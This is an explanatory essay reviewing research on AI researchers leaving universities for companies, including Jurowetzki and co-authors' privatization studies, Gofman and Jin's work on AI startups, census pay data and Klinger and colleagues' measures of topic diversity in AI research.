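# Roman Jurowetzki's privatization work and the evidence on industry dominance of AI research

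## What did Jurowetzki and his co-authors find about AI researchers moving to industry?

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have always moved between universities and companies, and more of them did so during the 2010s. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, began to outperform older methods at tasks such as recognizing images and speech, and companies such as Google and Facebook hired many of the academics who worked on it. The privatization of AI research is the resulting shift of researchers, and of the knowledge they produce, from universities and public institutes to companies. The net flow of researchers from universities to companies is usually called an AI brain drain.

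Roman Jurowetzki, who studies innovation at Aalborg University Business School in Denmark, has twice measured the movement of AI researchers into industry. He wrote a preprint in February 2021 with his Aalborg colleague Daniel Hain and with Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos, both then at Nesta, a British innovation foundation. Four years later, he and Hain published a journal article on the same question with Kevin Wirtz and Stefano Bianchini of the University of Strasbourg. Both studies found that companies gain more researchers from academia than they lose to it, and that they gain highly cited ones, but it is less clear what happens to the research afterwards.

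The preprint appeared two months after Timnit Gebru, co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, lost her job in a dispute over a paper on the biases and resource use of large language models. The authors feared that such public criticism might disappear if leading researchers all worked for companies. *Understanding Scientific Collaboration and Mobility* (Wirtz, 2023), a doctoral thesis that contains a draft of the later article, adds that, over time, universities could lose the competence to develop AI and the field could become locked into whichever methods suit organizations with large datasets and a lot of computing power.

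### How the authors read careers from papers

Jurowetzki and his co-authors used bibliometric data, which are records of papers with their authors, affiliations and citations, because they had no employment records. Nearly every paper names each author's institution, so one person's papers, in date order, trace a career. Someone might appear at Stanford in 2011 and 2013, then at Google from 2016. A switcher is a researcher whose papers show a university first and mainly a company later.

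For the preprint, the authors took 786,118 papers published from 2000 to 2020 from Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of scholarly work that Microsoft has since retired. According to the project's code repository, Nesta's *The Privatization of AI Research*, a paper counted as AI only if it carried the database's label for machine learning, deep learning or reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). This definition is narrower than AI as a whole and would mostly exclude a career spent on logic-based planning, for example. The authors are therefore comparing deep-learning researchers largely with people in other branches of machine learning.

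The authors kept only researchers whom they could observe for at least five years, because they could learn little about a career from a shorter record. That left 60,701 people, of whom 4,751, or 7.8%, were switchers. The percentage covers a period of up to 21 years and is not a yearly rate. The five-year rule excludes doctoral students who write two or three papers, graduate and join a company, which is probably one of the most common routes into industry.

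More researchers moved from universities to companies than from companies to universities, and Google was the main destination. Enough moved to universities, though, that the word "drain" can be misleading.

The most quoted figure is that 25% of moves out of the top five institutions in the Nature Index, a ranking by output in selected science journals, went to industry. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) restates this share of moves as a quarter of the AI researchers at those institutions, which is a far larger claim. If 100 of a university's 1,000 AI researchers change employer and 25 of them go to companies, the university has lost 2.5% of its AI researchers to industry. Most of the other 75 are still in academia or public research.

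### Why deep-learning researchers left more often

Jurowetzki and his co-authors used survival analysis to find out which researchers were likely to leave for industry. The method comes from medicine, where it is used to study how long patients live after a diagnosis or treatment. Here it measures the time until a researcher moves to a company. For each year a researcher is still at a university, the model estimates the chance that they move that year, given their record so far. The model also includes researchers who never move, treating them as people who had not left by the last year on record, whereas an average over switchers alone would leave them out.

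Each characteristic in such a model gets a coefficient, β. Raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power β gives the hazard ratio, which is how many times as likely a move is in a given year for one group as for another. A coefficient of zero gives a ratio of 1, meaning no difference between the groups.

The coefficient for deep learning was 0.568, a hazard ratio of about 1.76 (e^0.568). In any given year, a deep-learning researcher still in academia was therefore about 76% more likely to leave for industry than a comparable colleague in another area. When the authors added controls for citations and research networks, the coefficient fell to 0.177, a hazard ratio of about 1.19, and the gap shrank to about 19%.

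Most of the apparent link between deep learning and moving to industry therefore overlaps with being well cited and well connected. One reading is that companies hired researchers who were already widely cited, many of whom worked on deep learning in the 2010s. On this reading, reputation mattered more to recruiters than technical specialty, perhaps because well-known researchers attract other hires.

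Deep learning was fashionable, and working on it was a way to get cited. If the specialty raised a researcher's citations and those citations then drew the offer, controlling for citations removes part of the effect the authors wanted to measure. As estimates of how much deep learning raised a researcher's chances of moving, 1.19 is probably too low and 1.76 too high. The model also includes only completed moves, so it cannot separate companies' demand for researchers from researchers' own desire to move.

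Salary data would help explain these moves, but papers don't include it. *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a 2026 study, provides some by linking the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census employment data. The top 1% of publishing scientists in industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. Such a large premium at the top would probably lead prominent researchers to leave academia more often, whatever they worked on.

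### What happened to citations after the move

The preprint's other main result concerns influence, measured by citations. The authors used a difference-in-differences comparison: they matched switchers with similar academics who stayed, measured how each group's citations changed, and subtracted one change from the other. Comparing only the switchers' citations before and after the move would mislead, because citations change over a career even for people who don't move, and citations to machine learning soared in these years.

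They ranked researchers by citations each year, from 0 for the least cited to 1 for the most cited. For example, if a researcher rises from 0.70 to 0.80 after moving to industry, while a matched academic rises from 0.70 to 0.72, they would attribute the 0.08 difference between the two gains to the move.

That is also the size of the effect the authors found. Moving to industry came with a jump of 0.080 in citation rank, or eight places in a hundred. Then the advantage wore away by 0.007 a year relative to the matched academics. After t years it is

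0.080 − 0.007t

which gives 0.045 after five years and 0.010 after ten. It reaches zero at 0.080 ÷ 0.007, a little over eleven years. The authors say roughly ten.

This crossing point is less reliable than the jump. Switching became common only late in the period, so few switchers can have spent eleven years in industry by 2020. The date depends on extending a straight line fitted to the early years.

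The jump in citations may be partly due to timing, because companies tend to notice researchers who have just had a success. A researcher who publishes a celebrated paper in 2014 and joins Google in 2015 will collect citations to that paper for several years, so their citations will rise after the move even though they did the work before it. As the paper ages, their citations will fall back toward their usual level. This would produce a jump and a slow decline even if the new employer made no difference. Good matching can guard against this by pairing the researcher with one who had a similar success in the same year but stayed in academia.

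The authors do not say in the preprint whether they matched people only on the years before the move. If they also used later years, they chose the comparison group partly by its results. For example, if a switcher's citations doubled after the move, an academic with the same average over the whole career would probably have started higher and grown less, so the two would not have been equal at the start. The resulting error could go in either direction.

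### Whether this amounts to privatization

The authors see the fading advantage as a sign of the "privatisation" of AI knowledge. They argue that these high-impact researchers would have had more influence on public science in the long run if they had stayed in academia.

The arithmetic only weakly supports this. For the first eleven years after the move, the switchers have more influence on the published literature than their academic counterparts. If the linear trend continues after that, their cumulative loss does not cancel the earlier gain until almost 23 years after the move, which is longer than the period the data cover. Judged only by total citations, the typical move would therefore count as a benefit to science for most of a career.

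Citations are a poor measure of openness because they count only how often other researchers refer to published work. A company scientist could publish every result, release the code, and still fall in citation rank because management duties leave less time for papers. Another could publish one widely cited paper a year and keep everything of commercial value secret. The second scientist would look more successful by citation rank, despite withholding more knowledge.

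*Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) treats the same jump as evidence that companies have inherent advantages in doing influential research. Computing power, data and engineering help are the obvious candidates. If that is right, part of the gain is new knowledge that the researcher could not have produced at a university. The jump fits this account at least as well as it fits the one Jurowetzki and his co-authors give. The later decline is harder for this account to explain, because the company's computing power is still there after five years.

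More direct evidence would come from what researchers publish, patent or withhold. *Attention and Money Is All You Need* provides some of this evidence, finding that AI researchers who move to industry publish less and patent more. That is much closer to privatization in the ordinary sense, although a patent still discloses the invention.

The preprint's data may understate the problem. Researchers who join a company and stop publishing disappear from a database of papers. Their moves aren't counted because they can't be distinguished from retirement, illness or a change of profession. Yet these are the cases in which knowledge has most plainly left the public sphere. The switchers who remain visible work at companies that allow publication, probably in the parts that most resemble a university. The count of 4,751 switchers is therefore better read as a minimum, and the citation jump describes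 only people who kept publishing.

For the movement of people, then, the 2021 evidence is good, if incomplete. For the movement of knowledge it is mostly suggestive.

### The 2025 article

Jurowetzki, Hain, Wirtz and Bianchini returned to the question in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), published in *AI and Society*. They used OpenAlex, the free catalog built to replace Microsoft Academic Graph. They looked at whether the character of the work changed as well as at citations, which avoids part of the difficulty with the preprint.

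Accounts of the article put its dataset at either 1.7 million papers or nearly seven million. The draft in Wirtz's thesis suggests that the counts may come from different stages of the data collection. The authors began with 402 keywords for AI and machine learning and collected papers from 2000 to 2021 that carried at least two of them. This gave 1.7 million papers by 2.3 million people, many of whom had only used an AI method once in some other field. The authors then added everything else these people had written, to cover their whole careers, which raised the total to 10.6 million papers. Next they kept only researchers who had at least three AI papers or whose publications were at least half about AI. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an inventory of 105 studies, lists the published article with 1.7 million papers and 143,000 researchers.

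In the draft, the authors also account for noisy affiliations. A summer internship can put a company's name on a student's paper, and a visiting post can make a professor seem to have moved. For each year, they assigned a researcher to the institution on most of that year's papers, and they counted a move only when the new affiliation lasted two years in a row. This reduces false moves but misses some short real ones.

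The evidence on who leaves is clearer than it was in 2021. Young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions are the most likely to leave, and many join large technology firms. The census-based study also finds that industry draws younger researchers, and it supports this without inferring people's jobs from their papers. Wirtz also finds that researchers outside AI are more likely to leave academia overall, often for hospitals or public research organizations. AI researchers are much more likely to move to companies, though only roughly 1% do so in a given year.

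Jurowetzki and his co-authors also report in the draft that researchers with highly novel work tend to stay in academia. The novelty score measures how unusual a paper's combination of earlier ideas or references is, so a paper that joins two literatures nobody had cited together scores high. If less novel researchers leave, company research would look less novel than university research even if moving changed nobody's work. Comparing the two sectors at one moment could not separate this selection from the effect of moving, so the researchers again used difference-in-differences, which follows the same people before and after the move.

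Jurowetzki and his co-authors found that researchers' work became less novel after they moved to industry. Impact also fell, according to the published article's abstract, whereas the 2023 preprint by the same four authors reported a rise in citations. The difference is probably one of emphasis. The preprint describes a short burst of impact right after the move, followed by a decline in later years. Wu and colleagues quote the published version as saying that, as their time in industry grows, researchers produce "less cited, disruptive, and novel science", which is compatible with an early rise. If so, both versions found the same rise and decline, but the later abstract mentions only the decline.

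The claim that moving to industry reduces a researcher's impact holds for the later years but, on the 2021 estimates, not for the first decade. The draft calls its burst of impact short-term, which suggests that it faded in less than eleven years. The studies used different databases, definitions of AI and measures of impact, so the difference in duration need not reflect a real change.

Disruption, the third quality in that quotation, is different from novelty. A disruptive paper makes earlier approaches obsolete, and one sign of this is that later authors cite it without also citing the work it built on. Most of the studies that Wu and colleagues list show disruptiveness falling across science and technology over the decades, though one finds that AI research became more disruptive after 2014. A general decline would also affect the academics who stayed, so comparing the switchers with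 them removes its effect. The article is therefore evidence about what happens to people who change sector, and only weak evidence about a decline in innovation as a whole.

The fall in novelty fits the worries of Jurowetzki and his co-authors better than anything in the preprint. It is what we would expect if companies prefer projects with a foreseeable use, and it bears on whether company involvement narrows the range of AI research, which Klinger and co-authors have studied directly. But novelty could also fall for an innocent reason, because researchers who join a large laboratory may spend years making one approach work at scale. Their papers on that approach cite familiar earlier work and score low on novelty, but may be very useful.

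The draft's sample also excludes anyone who published no AI papers after the move. This was hard to avoid, since those researchers had no papers to score. The declines in novelty and impact therefore come from researchers who were still publishing on AI. People whose work went entirely in-house are missing from the 2025 results, much as they were from the 2021 results.

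## What happens to universities and public knowledge when AI researchers leave?

Jurowetzki and his co-authors followed researchers who moved to companies and kept publishing. Their data could not include the students those researchers left behind or the researchers who moved and never published again. Economists have studied both groups using startup databases, payroll records and the reviews of rejected conference papers.

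### Students of the professors who left

Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin (2024) asked in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* whether students start fewer AI companies after their university loses AI professors. They first circulated the study in 2019, and the *Journal of Finance* published it five years later. Metz (2019), who covered the first draft for the *New York Times*, reported 41 departures in 2018, whereas Gofman and Jin (2022) counted 40 in a later revision.

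They found the professors on LinkedIn, partly by searching for the names of 7,650 people who had reviewed papers or served on committees for the largest AI conferences. They kept the 4,086 profiles of people who had held a tenured or tenure-track post and checked them for new company affiliations. Between 2004 and 2018, 211 AI professors at North American universities gained one, 149 by joining a company and 62 by founding a startup. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind hired 22 of them. The true total is probably higher, because the LinkedIn sample covered an average of only 71% of AI professors at four universities where they checked.

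Seventy of the 211 professors counted as departures kept a university post. Professors with joint posts can still teach, and Gofman told Simon Business School, for *The AI brain drain*, that the first draft had left open whether they caused as much harm as those who left completely. Joint posts may be getting rarer, though Fortune (2025) found professors divided on this. One at New York University blamed companies that pay millions for full-time commitment.

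For the students, Gofman and Jin used Crunchbase, a database of startups. They identified 504 people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and went on to found AI companies. For each university they calculated the share of AI professors who left each year, and averaged it over the six years before a class graduated. They then estimated this equation for every university and graduation year:

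ln(1 + founders) = year effect + university effect + β × departures + φ × department rank + error

The university effect accounts for lasting advantages, such as Stanford's closeness to investors, and the year effect accounts for the general AI boom. β therefore depends on whether a university that lost more professors than usual later produced fewer founders than usual, compared with other universities at the time.

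For tenured professors, β was −2.596. If a university with seven AI professors, the sample average, loses one tenured professor in six years, its average yearly loss is 1 ÷ 7 ÷ 6, or about 0.024, which implies a fall of about 6% (2.596 × 0.024 = 0.062). Gofman and Jin put the effect of one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in departures, at about 5%. The absolute effect is small because the average university produced only 0.67 AI founders a year, so it would lose at most about a tenth of a founder.

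The estimated effect on funding is much larger. When tenured departures four to six years before graduation were one standard deviation higher, graduates' AI startups raised about 20% less early-stage money, a drop of $1.66 million. That standard deviation is 0.012, or about one departure in three years at a university with 28 AI professors. This is a large effect to attribute to one professor leaving, and Crunchbase had funding amounts for only 276 of the AI startups, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

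The whole effect came from tenured professors leaving. Losing untenured professors made no detectable difference, perhaps because some had failed to get tenure and few supervised doctoral students. The effect was strongest for deep-learning professors and at universities with top-ten computer science departments. It appeared among founders with master's degrees or doctorates, but not clearly among those with only a bachelor's.

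### Why Gofman and Jin point to lost teaching

Nobody can assign professors to companies at random, so Gofman and Jin had to rule out other reasons why a university might both lose AI professors and produce fewer AI founders. If a university cut its budget or the local economy weakened, its graduates would probably start fewer software companies of every kind. Gofman and Jin therefore looked at 1,531 graduates of the same universities who founded information technology companies outside AI, and found that the departures had no significant effect on this group. Local conditions are also an unlikely explanation because 87% of the AI founders set up in a different city from their university. Gofman and Jin also argue that professors left because companies offered more money, data and computing power, not because of trouble at the university.

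These checks are good, but they don't rule out problems specific to AI. A university that lost interest in AI might lose its AI professors and, some years later, its AI founders, while its other software startups were unaffected. Controlling for the whole computer science department's ranking would account for only part of this.

The main evidence that departures hurt students through lost teaching is their timing. Departures of tenured professors four to six years before students graduated reduced the number who became founders, while departures closer to graduation had no significant effect. Gofman and Jin infer that students lose most when a professor leaves before they enroll and never teaches them. If the cause were professors taking their best students with them, departures closer to graduation should matter more.

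The timing of a departure is only a rough guide to whether a professor taught a student. A doctorate often takes five years or more, so a professor who left four years before graduation may well have taught the student. For funding, recent tenured departures also had an effect of about 17%, but it became insignificant when the analysis excluded master's students. Their programs are so short that a professor who left two or three years before they graduated would usually have gone before they enrolled.

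Gofman and Jin tested whether good students had started to choose other universities. They traced 424 AI doctoral students with prestigious fellowships and found no sign that professors' departures put them off a university. But only about a quarter of the founders had doctorates, so the test doesn't cover most of them. Losing introductions to investors would probably hurt startups near the university most, but founders who moved away were more affected. A loss of general skills such as leadership would not explain why losing deep-learning professors mattered so much.

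Companies may instead have hired the graduates who would otherwise have started firms, and this explanation is harder to dismiss. A professor's move might alert recruiters to the university. Gofman and Jin reply that recruiters would not need four years to notice and already know the top-ten departments. Their reply is reasonable, but they observe only the graduates who founded companies, so they cannot check what the others did. They call lost knowledge the "most consistent explanation", which seems about right.

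If Gofman and Jin are right, the citation results in the privatization papers don't capture all of the harm. A researcher whose citations rise after joining Google may look like a gain for public science for years, but the move can hurt students immediately, because reading a professor's papers is a poor substitute for asking the professor questions. This harm probably comes from a minority of moves, because most of the 4,751 researchers who switched to industry in the 2021 preprint were probably not tenured professors, and Gofman and Jin found no effect on startups when untenured professors left.

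### Pay and publishing in US Census records

*Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a census-based study by Ufuk Akcigit, Craig Chikis, Emin Dinlersoz and Nathan Goldschlag, uses payroll records, so it could follow researchers after they stopped publishing. The records also show how much more companies pay than universities, which earlier studies could only assume. In 2001, the pay threshold for the top 1% of researchers was $595,000 in industry and $301,000 in academia, in 2015 dollars. By 2021, the thresholds were $1.94 million and $392,000. Average academic pay for AI researchers fell by 22% in real terms, although Akcigit and his colleagues think this is partly because the sample came to include more doctoral students and adjuncts. The industry figures omit unexercised stock options, so the gap at the top was probably even wider.

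These data end before the bidding for researchers that followed ChatGPT's release, and prominent academics are still leaving. Tiku (2026) reported in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that the Toronto mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced in July 2026 that he was moving to OpenAI's safety division, minutes after winning the most prestigious award in mathematics.

Akcigit and colleagues find that the share of academic AI researchers who left each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s, well above the roughly 1% in Wirtz's thesis. Part of the difference is probably that they count people who no longer publish. They also cover only the United States and treat every job outside a university or business school as industry, including jobs in hospitals, where many of the researchers over 45 went.

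Younger researchers left most often. Among those under 40, the yearly rate of leaving rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. After 2017 the growth came from moves to incumbents, defined in the study as firms at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees, while moves to other firms stayed flat. Google, a very large employer founded in 1998, turned 20 in 2018, so some of this shift may only reflect its reclassification as an incumbent.

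The study compared researchers who moved from a university to industry with researchers who moved between universities. Academics who stayed put would have been a worse comparison group, because changing jobs can itself disrupt research or follow a burst of success. The two groups had similar trends before they moved. Three years afterward, the researchers in industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year than the comparison suggests they would have at another university. They were also receiving 530% more patents and earning 63% more.

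The increase in patenting looks large because few academics patent much to begin with. The chance of receiving any patent in a given year rose by only six percentage points, while the chance of publishing any paper fell by 30. Most researchers who moved therefore did not replace their papers with patents. Some of the missing work presumably went into products or stayed secret, and some may never have been done, but payroll records don't show how much of each.

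Even so, this is the best evidence that moving to industry reduces what researchers make public, and the totals are consistent with it. By 2019, 68% of the AI researchers in the sample worked outside universities, up from 48% in 2001, but industry's share of AI papers had risen only from 27% to 32%.

### What rejected conference papers add

Francesca Miserocchi, Savannah Noray and Alice Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied how companies choose whom to hire. They matched people who had written computer science conference papers to online career profiles, which gave them job histories for about 150,000 people. For this question, they focused on the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that publishes its rejected submissions along with the referees' scores.

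Whether a borderline paper gets into ICLR depends partly on luck, so comparing accepted and rejected authors comes close to a natural experiment. Miserocchi and colleagues studied about 18,000 people who first submitted between 2017 and 2020, matching accepted authors with rejected ones who had similar scores, backgrounds and job histories. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two. Many rejected papers are eventually published elsewhere, so the full effect of publishing may be larger than these estimates.

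Accepted and rejected authors with similar records presumably want similar jobs, so the difference between them probably comes mostly from how employers respond to a publication. Researchers could not have found this using citation data, which don't include rejected papers. The effect of acceptance was largest for students and postdocs, who also became 10 percentage points more likely to join one of the conference's corporate sponsors within three years.

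Among students, acceptance moved men toward the top firms and women toward tenure-track posts. This fits the census data, in which women's share of AI researchers rose from 16% to 29% in academia but only from 19% to 23% in industry.

To measure how joining a top firm affects publishing, Miserocchi and colleagues compared researchers who did so with others who took tenure-track jobs. Five years later, those at the firms were publishing 57% less relative to the tenure-track group. The gap was 46% in AI and about 65% in other areas of computer science. This is close to the census result, despite different data and a different comparison group. New tenure-track professors have to publish to keep their jobs, so they are a high benchmark.

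The authors estimate from these declines that the public record loses 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 other computer science papers each year. They caution that this estimate is too high if researchers publish unusually heavily before a move in order to get hired, and too low if the people who joined firms were on a faster upward path than their academic peers.

Another reason to think the estimate is too high is that it in effect assumes everyone who joined a top firm would otherwise have had a tenure-track job, but universities have a limited number of those. If a researcher turns one down for Google, someone else usually takes it and publishes papers too. The public then loses the difference between the two people's output, plus whatever the second person would have published in another job. This loss could still be large if the best researchers are the ones leaving, but it is probably well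 below 3,000 papers a year.

Paper counts also don't show how unevenly researchers' influence changed. Those who joined top firms produced more AI papers that ranked in the top tenth by citations, but fewer such papers in the rest of computer science. They also became 10 percentage points less likely to produce any public work that others cited. The citation jump in the 2021 preprint therefore mostly reflects the researchers who wrote very influential papers, not those who stopped producing cited public work.

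### Whether companies are "hoarding" researchers

Jurowetzki and his co-authors accuse the private sector of hoarding AI researchers in the title of their 2025 article. They use "hoarding" loosely, to mean that the sector takes in many more researchers than it gives back. Economists also use the word for a more deliberate practice, in which a company hires or keeps people partly so that its rivals can't hire them. *Startup Acquisitions* (2023) models this motive in companies that buy startups for their staff.

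According to Truth on the Market's *Gotta Catch ’Em All*, Shaolong Wu of Harvard Business School and Zefan Qian of Georgetown argue that large companies sometimes deliberately hire top AI researchers without putting them to work. Such researchers are scarce, so challengers can't hire the ones a dominant firm keeps idle. This protects the firm's existing profits, but society loses the discoveries the researchers would have made elsewhere. Wu and Qian propose limits on garden leave, in which a company pays a departing employee to stay home for months instead of joining a competitor.

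*Truth on the Market* is the blog of the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), which describes itself as a nonprofit, nonpartisan research and policy center. ICLE also submits comments to regulators and is generally skeptical of expanding antitrust enforcement, so it is not a neutral source. Wu and Qian's data show that a group of software firms kept more of their skilled employees after the Supreme Court weakened their patent protection. ICLE argues that the idle researchers, excluded rivals and lost innovation all come from the model's assumptions.

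ICLE has the stronger argument. A firm that can no longer rely on patents has an obvious reason to keep the people who know how its software works, even if it does not intend to harm a competitor. We would expect firms to keep more staff under either explanation.

Other evidence makes the strategic claim more plausible without establishing it for AI. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone* (2023) reports that when an established company hires an inventor, the inventor earns 12.6% more than at a young firm and produces 6 to 11% less innovation. Hoarding could explain this pattern, but so could comfortable jobs in slow bureaucracies. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) reports that the leading firms take a growing share of the AI staff that companies hire. This shows that talent is becoming more concentrated,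 but not why the firms want it.

The rise in patenting in the census data is some evidence that companies don't leave researchers idle, since idle people don't usually produce patents. It doesn't settle the matter, because a company can also use patents to block rivals. Showing strategic hoarding would require finding researchers whom a company pays well, uses little and would let go if no competitor wanted them. The 2025 article has no such evidence, and its findings about careers and novelty don't depend on it.

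## Does company involvement narrow what AI research studies?

Companies can influence which questions AI researchers pursue even if the people they hire keep publishing. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, examined whether AI research was concentrating on fewer topics and whether companies covered a narrower range than universities. They posted the study a few months before two of them co-wrote the privatization preprint, and revised it in January 2022. They found that company research was narrower and that the field as a whole had stopped getting broader, but the evidence that the first caused the second is weak.

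### Why a narrow field could be a problem

People can usually build a technology in several ways, and the best one depends on the use. Early cars ran on steam, electricity or gasoline. Once one design gets ahead, its lead can grow for reasons that have little to do with quality, as mechanics learn to repair it, suppliers make parts for it, and investors lose interest in the alternatives. Economists call the result lock-in. Klinger and colleagues give the example of nuclear power, where early military demand led the industry to settle on a light-water reactor that was less suitable for civilian use.

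They worried that deep learning was going the same way. Its early successes led companies to buy more chips and collect more data, which made it work even better and left other methods further behind. Critics at the time described it as brittle, energy-hungry and hard to inspect. If those problems had proved fatal after most researchers had left other methods, the field would have had no replacement ready.

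Research on many methods guards against this, because nobody knows in advance which will matter. Backpropagation, which works out how to adjust each connection in a neural network, had little practical use for decades, but became a basis of deep learning once computers were fast enough. Older methods can also improve the dominant one. The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, an essay about the study, gives the example of AlphaGo, which beat a Go champion in 2016 by combining deep learning with traditional ways of searching through possible moves.

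A company has weaker reasons than the public to support an unpopular method. If the method succeeds after 20 years, competitors will probably get much of the benefit, whereas a small improvement to a search engine pays off right away. The largest technology companies also own the data and computers that deep learning needs, so they gain from its dominance in a way that a hospital or a small university does not. Academics face some of the same pressure, because work on a popular method is more likely to be published. If this argument is right, research should narrow everywhere, but more so in companies.

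Klinger and colleagues concede that some diversity has no value. Academics may stick with an old method out of habit, or because they lack the skills and computers for a newer one, and a field becomes more efficient when it drops methods that lead nowhere. Deep learning has since advanced much further than many of its critics expected, which makes the concentration of effort look better than it did in 2020. This weakens the case that the concentration was already harming the field, but it doesn't refute the lock-in argument, in which the dominant design also works well at first.

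### How Klinger and colleagues measured diversity

Klinger and colleagues took their data from arXiv, the website where many AI researchers post papers before peer review. They started with about 89,000 papers from four core AI categories, out of 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020. They then added papers from other categories if the abstracts used AI vocabulary unusually often, for a total of about 110,000.

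The authors then used a topic model, an algorithm that groups words by how often they occur together, to identify what the papers were about. For example, it grouped "bandit," "arm" and "Thompson sampling" into a topic about learning by trying different options. The model produced 750 topics. The authors dropped 193, mostly stock academic phrases, and described each paper as a mixture of the rest.

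They identified company papers by matching authors' affiliations in Microsoft Academic Graph to a directory that labels each institution as a company, a university or something else. They corrected the records of DeepMind and OpenAI by hand. A paper counted as company research if at least one author worked at a company, and 60% of these papers also had an author at a university or other educational institution. This overlap probably makes companies and universities look more alike than they are.

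Thematic diversity depends on how many topics a set of papers covers, how evenly the papers are spread over them, and how different the topics are from one another. Klinger and colleagues used three measures that weigh these factors differently. In the formulas below, pᵢ is topic i's share of the papers and dᵢⱼ is the distance between topics i and j, which is small if the two often appear in the same papers.

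Balance measures evenness. One version subtracts the sum of the squared shares from 1, so that it is zero if every paper is on one topic:

B = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

The Rao–Stirling index also takes distance into account. It multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them and adds up the results:

R = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ, counting each pair once

Weitzman's measure ignores the shares. It joins the closest topics first, then joins the resulting groups until only one is left, and adds up the distances h at which the joins happen:

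W = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ₋₁, for n topics

Suppose a company and a university each publish ten papers on image recognition, language and logic-based planning. Suppose also that image recognition and language are close together, at a distance of 0.2, and that planning is 0.8 away from both.

| | Company (invented) | University (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition papers | 5 | 5 |
| Language papers | 4 | 1 |
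| Planning papers | 1 | 4 |
| Balance | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Rao–Stirling | 0.112 | 0.202 |
| Weitzman | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For the company, the Rao–Stirling index is (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.112. The university scores almost twice as high because its second-largest topic is far from its largest. Balance does not reflect this difference, since both have shares of 50%, 40% and 10%. Weitzman's measure does not reflect it either, and would still be 1.0 if only one in ten thousand of the company's papers were about planning. It therefore shows which ideas somebody is still working on, but gives little information about how much work they get.

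### Whether the field narrowed over time

Balance and the Rao–Stirling index rose steeply after 2012 and leveled off from about 2017. Weitzman's measure rose and leveled off earlier. Klinger and colleagues got broadly similar results when they used a different topic model, identified AI papers differently, or used the same number of papers from each year.

The plateau is notable because about 60% of the AI papers appeared after 2018, and we might expect so many new papers to cover new topics. Topics also became more closely connected. In a network that links topics appearing in the same papers, the average path between two topics shortened from 5.8 steps in 2013–2016 to 5.2 in 2019–2020.

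The evidence that diversity declined is weaker. Klinger and colleagues studied 118 organizations with at least 100 AI papers each, from 2018 to 2020. Balance within these organizations fell from year to year in all six versions of the analysis, but the fall was clearly distinguishable from chance in only two. Diversity rose on Weitzman's measure. "Stagnation" describes these results better than the "narrowing" in the study's title.

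Companies also can't have caused the plateau simply by writing a larger share of the papers. The 15 most active companies took part in about a quarter of AI papers between 2015 and 2019, and in slightly under a fifth in early 2020, because everyone else's output was growing faster. If companies held back the field's diversity in those years, they must have done it mainly by changing what other people worked on.

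All of this predates ChatGPT and the rush into large language models. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares how much the topics of papers differed within each discipline before and after 2022. Topic diversity hardly changed in physics and mathematics, but computer science was concentrating on areas such as deep learning and generative AI. That fits what Klinger and colleagues feared, although the comparison covers all of computer science and doesn't separate companies from universities.

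The same study also shows that boilerplate can distort the method's results. Diversity in the health and life sciences seemed to fall sharply after 2022, but much of the fall disappeared when the researchers removed 105 boilerplate phrases, because the papers had become more alike largely in format. Klinger and colleagues took a similar precaution when they dropped the generic topics.

### Whether companies are narrower than universities

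The gap in diversity between company research and other research is better established than the trend. Among papers posted after 2015, company research was less diverse on every version of every measure. A small collection of papers tends to cover fewer topics than a large one, and companies publish less than universities, so Klinger and colleagues also compared random samples of 1,000 papers from each group. They repeated this 30 times for each measure and still found company research less diverse.

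Companies concentrated on computer vision, language, information retrieval (including search and recommendations), and the hardware and software for running deep learning at scale. They did less work on symbolic methods, which use explicit logical rules, and on statistical methods outside deep learning. They also paid less attention to health and to the ethical and legal side of AI.

The result on ethics is less certain than the others. In *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, Michael Färber and Lazaros Tampakis describe a study by Hagendorff and Meding, who searched about 10,000 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences for terms related to social impact and found no significant difference between companies and universities. This may be because these conferences mostly publish technical work, while much academic writing on AI ethics appears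 elsewhere and could still be posted on arXiv.

Whether the gap survives statistical controls depends on which controls. For the 118 organizations, Klinger and colleagues estimated

diversity = constant + β₁ × company + β₂ × log(number of papers) + year effect + error

On the three versions of balance, the company coefficient β₁ was −0.41, −0.19 and −0.37, so companies' research was less diverse than that of other organizations that published the same number of papers in the same year, though the middle figure could easily be due to chance. When the authors added a separate effect for each organization, all three coefficients became positive, and none was distinguishable from zero. Across all measures and versions, only five of the 18 company coefficients were clearly distinguishable from zero, and all five were negative.

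The change of sign means less than it seems to, because Google is a company in every year of the data, and a model with a separate effect for Google cannot also estimate the effect of being a company. For the same reason, the OECD essay goes too far in describing the gap as holding after controlling for unobserved characteristics of each organization. On some measures, the gap holds after controlling for the number of papers and the year.

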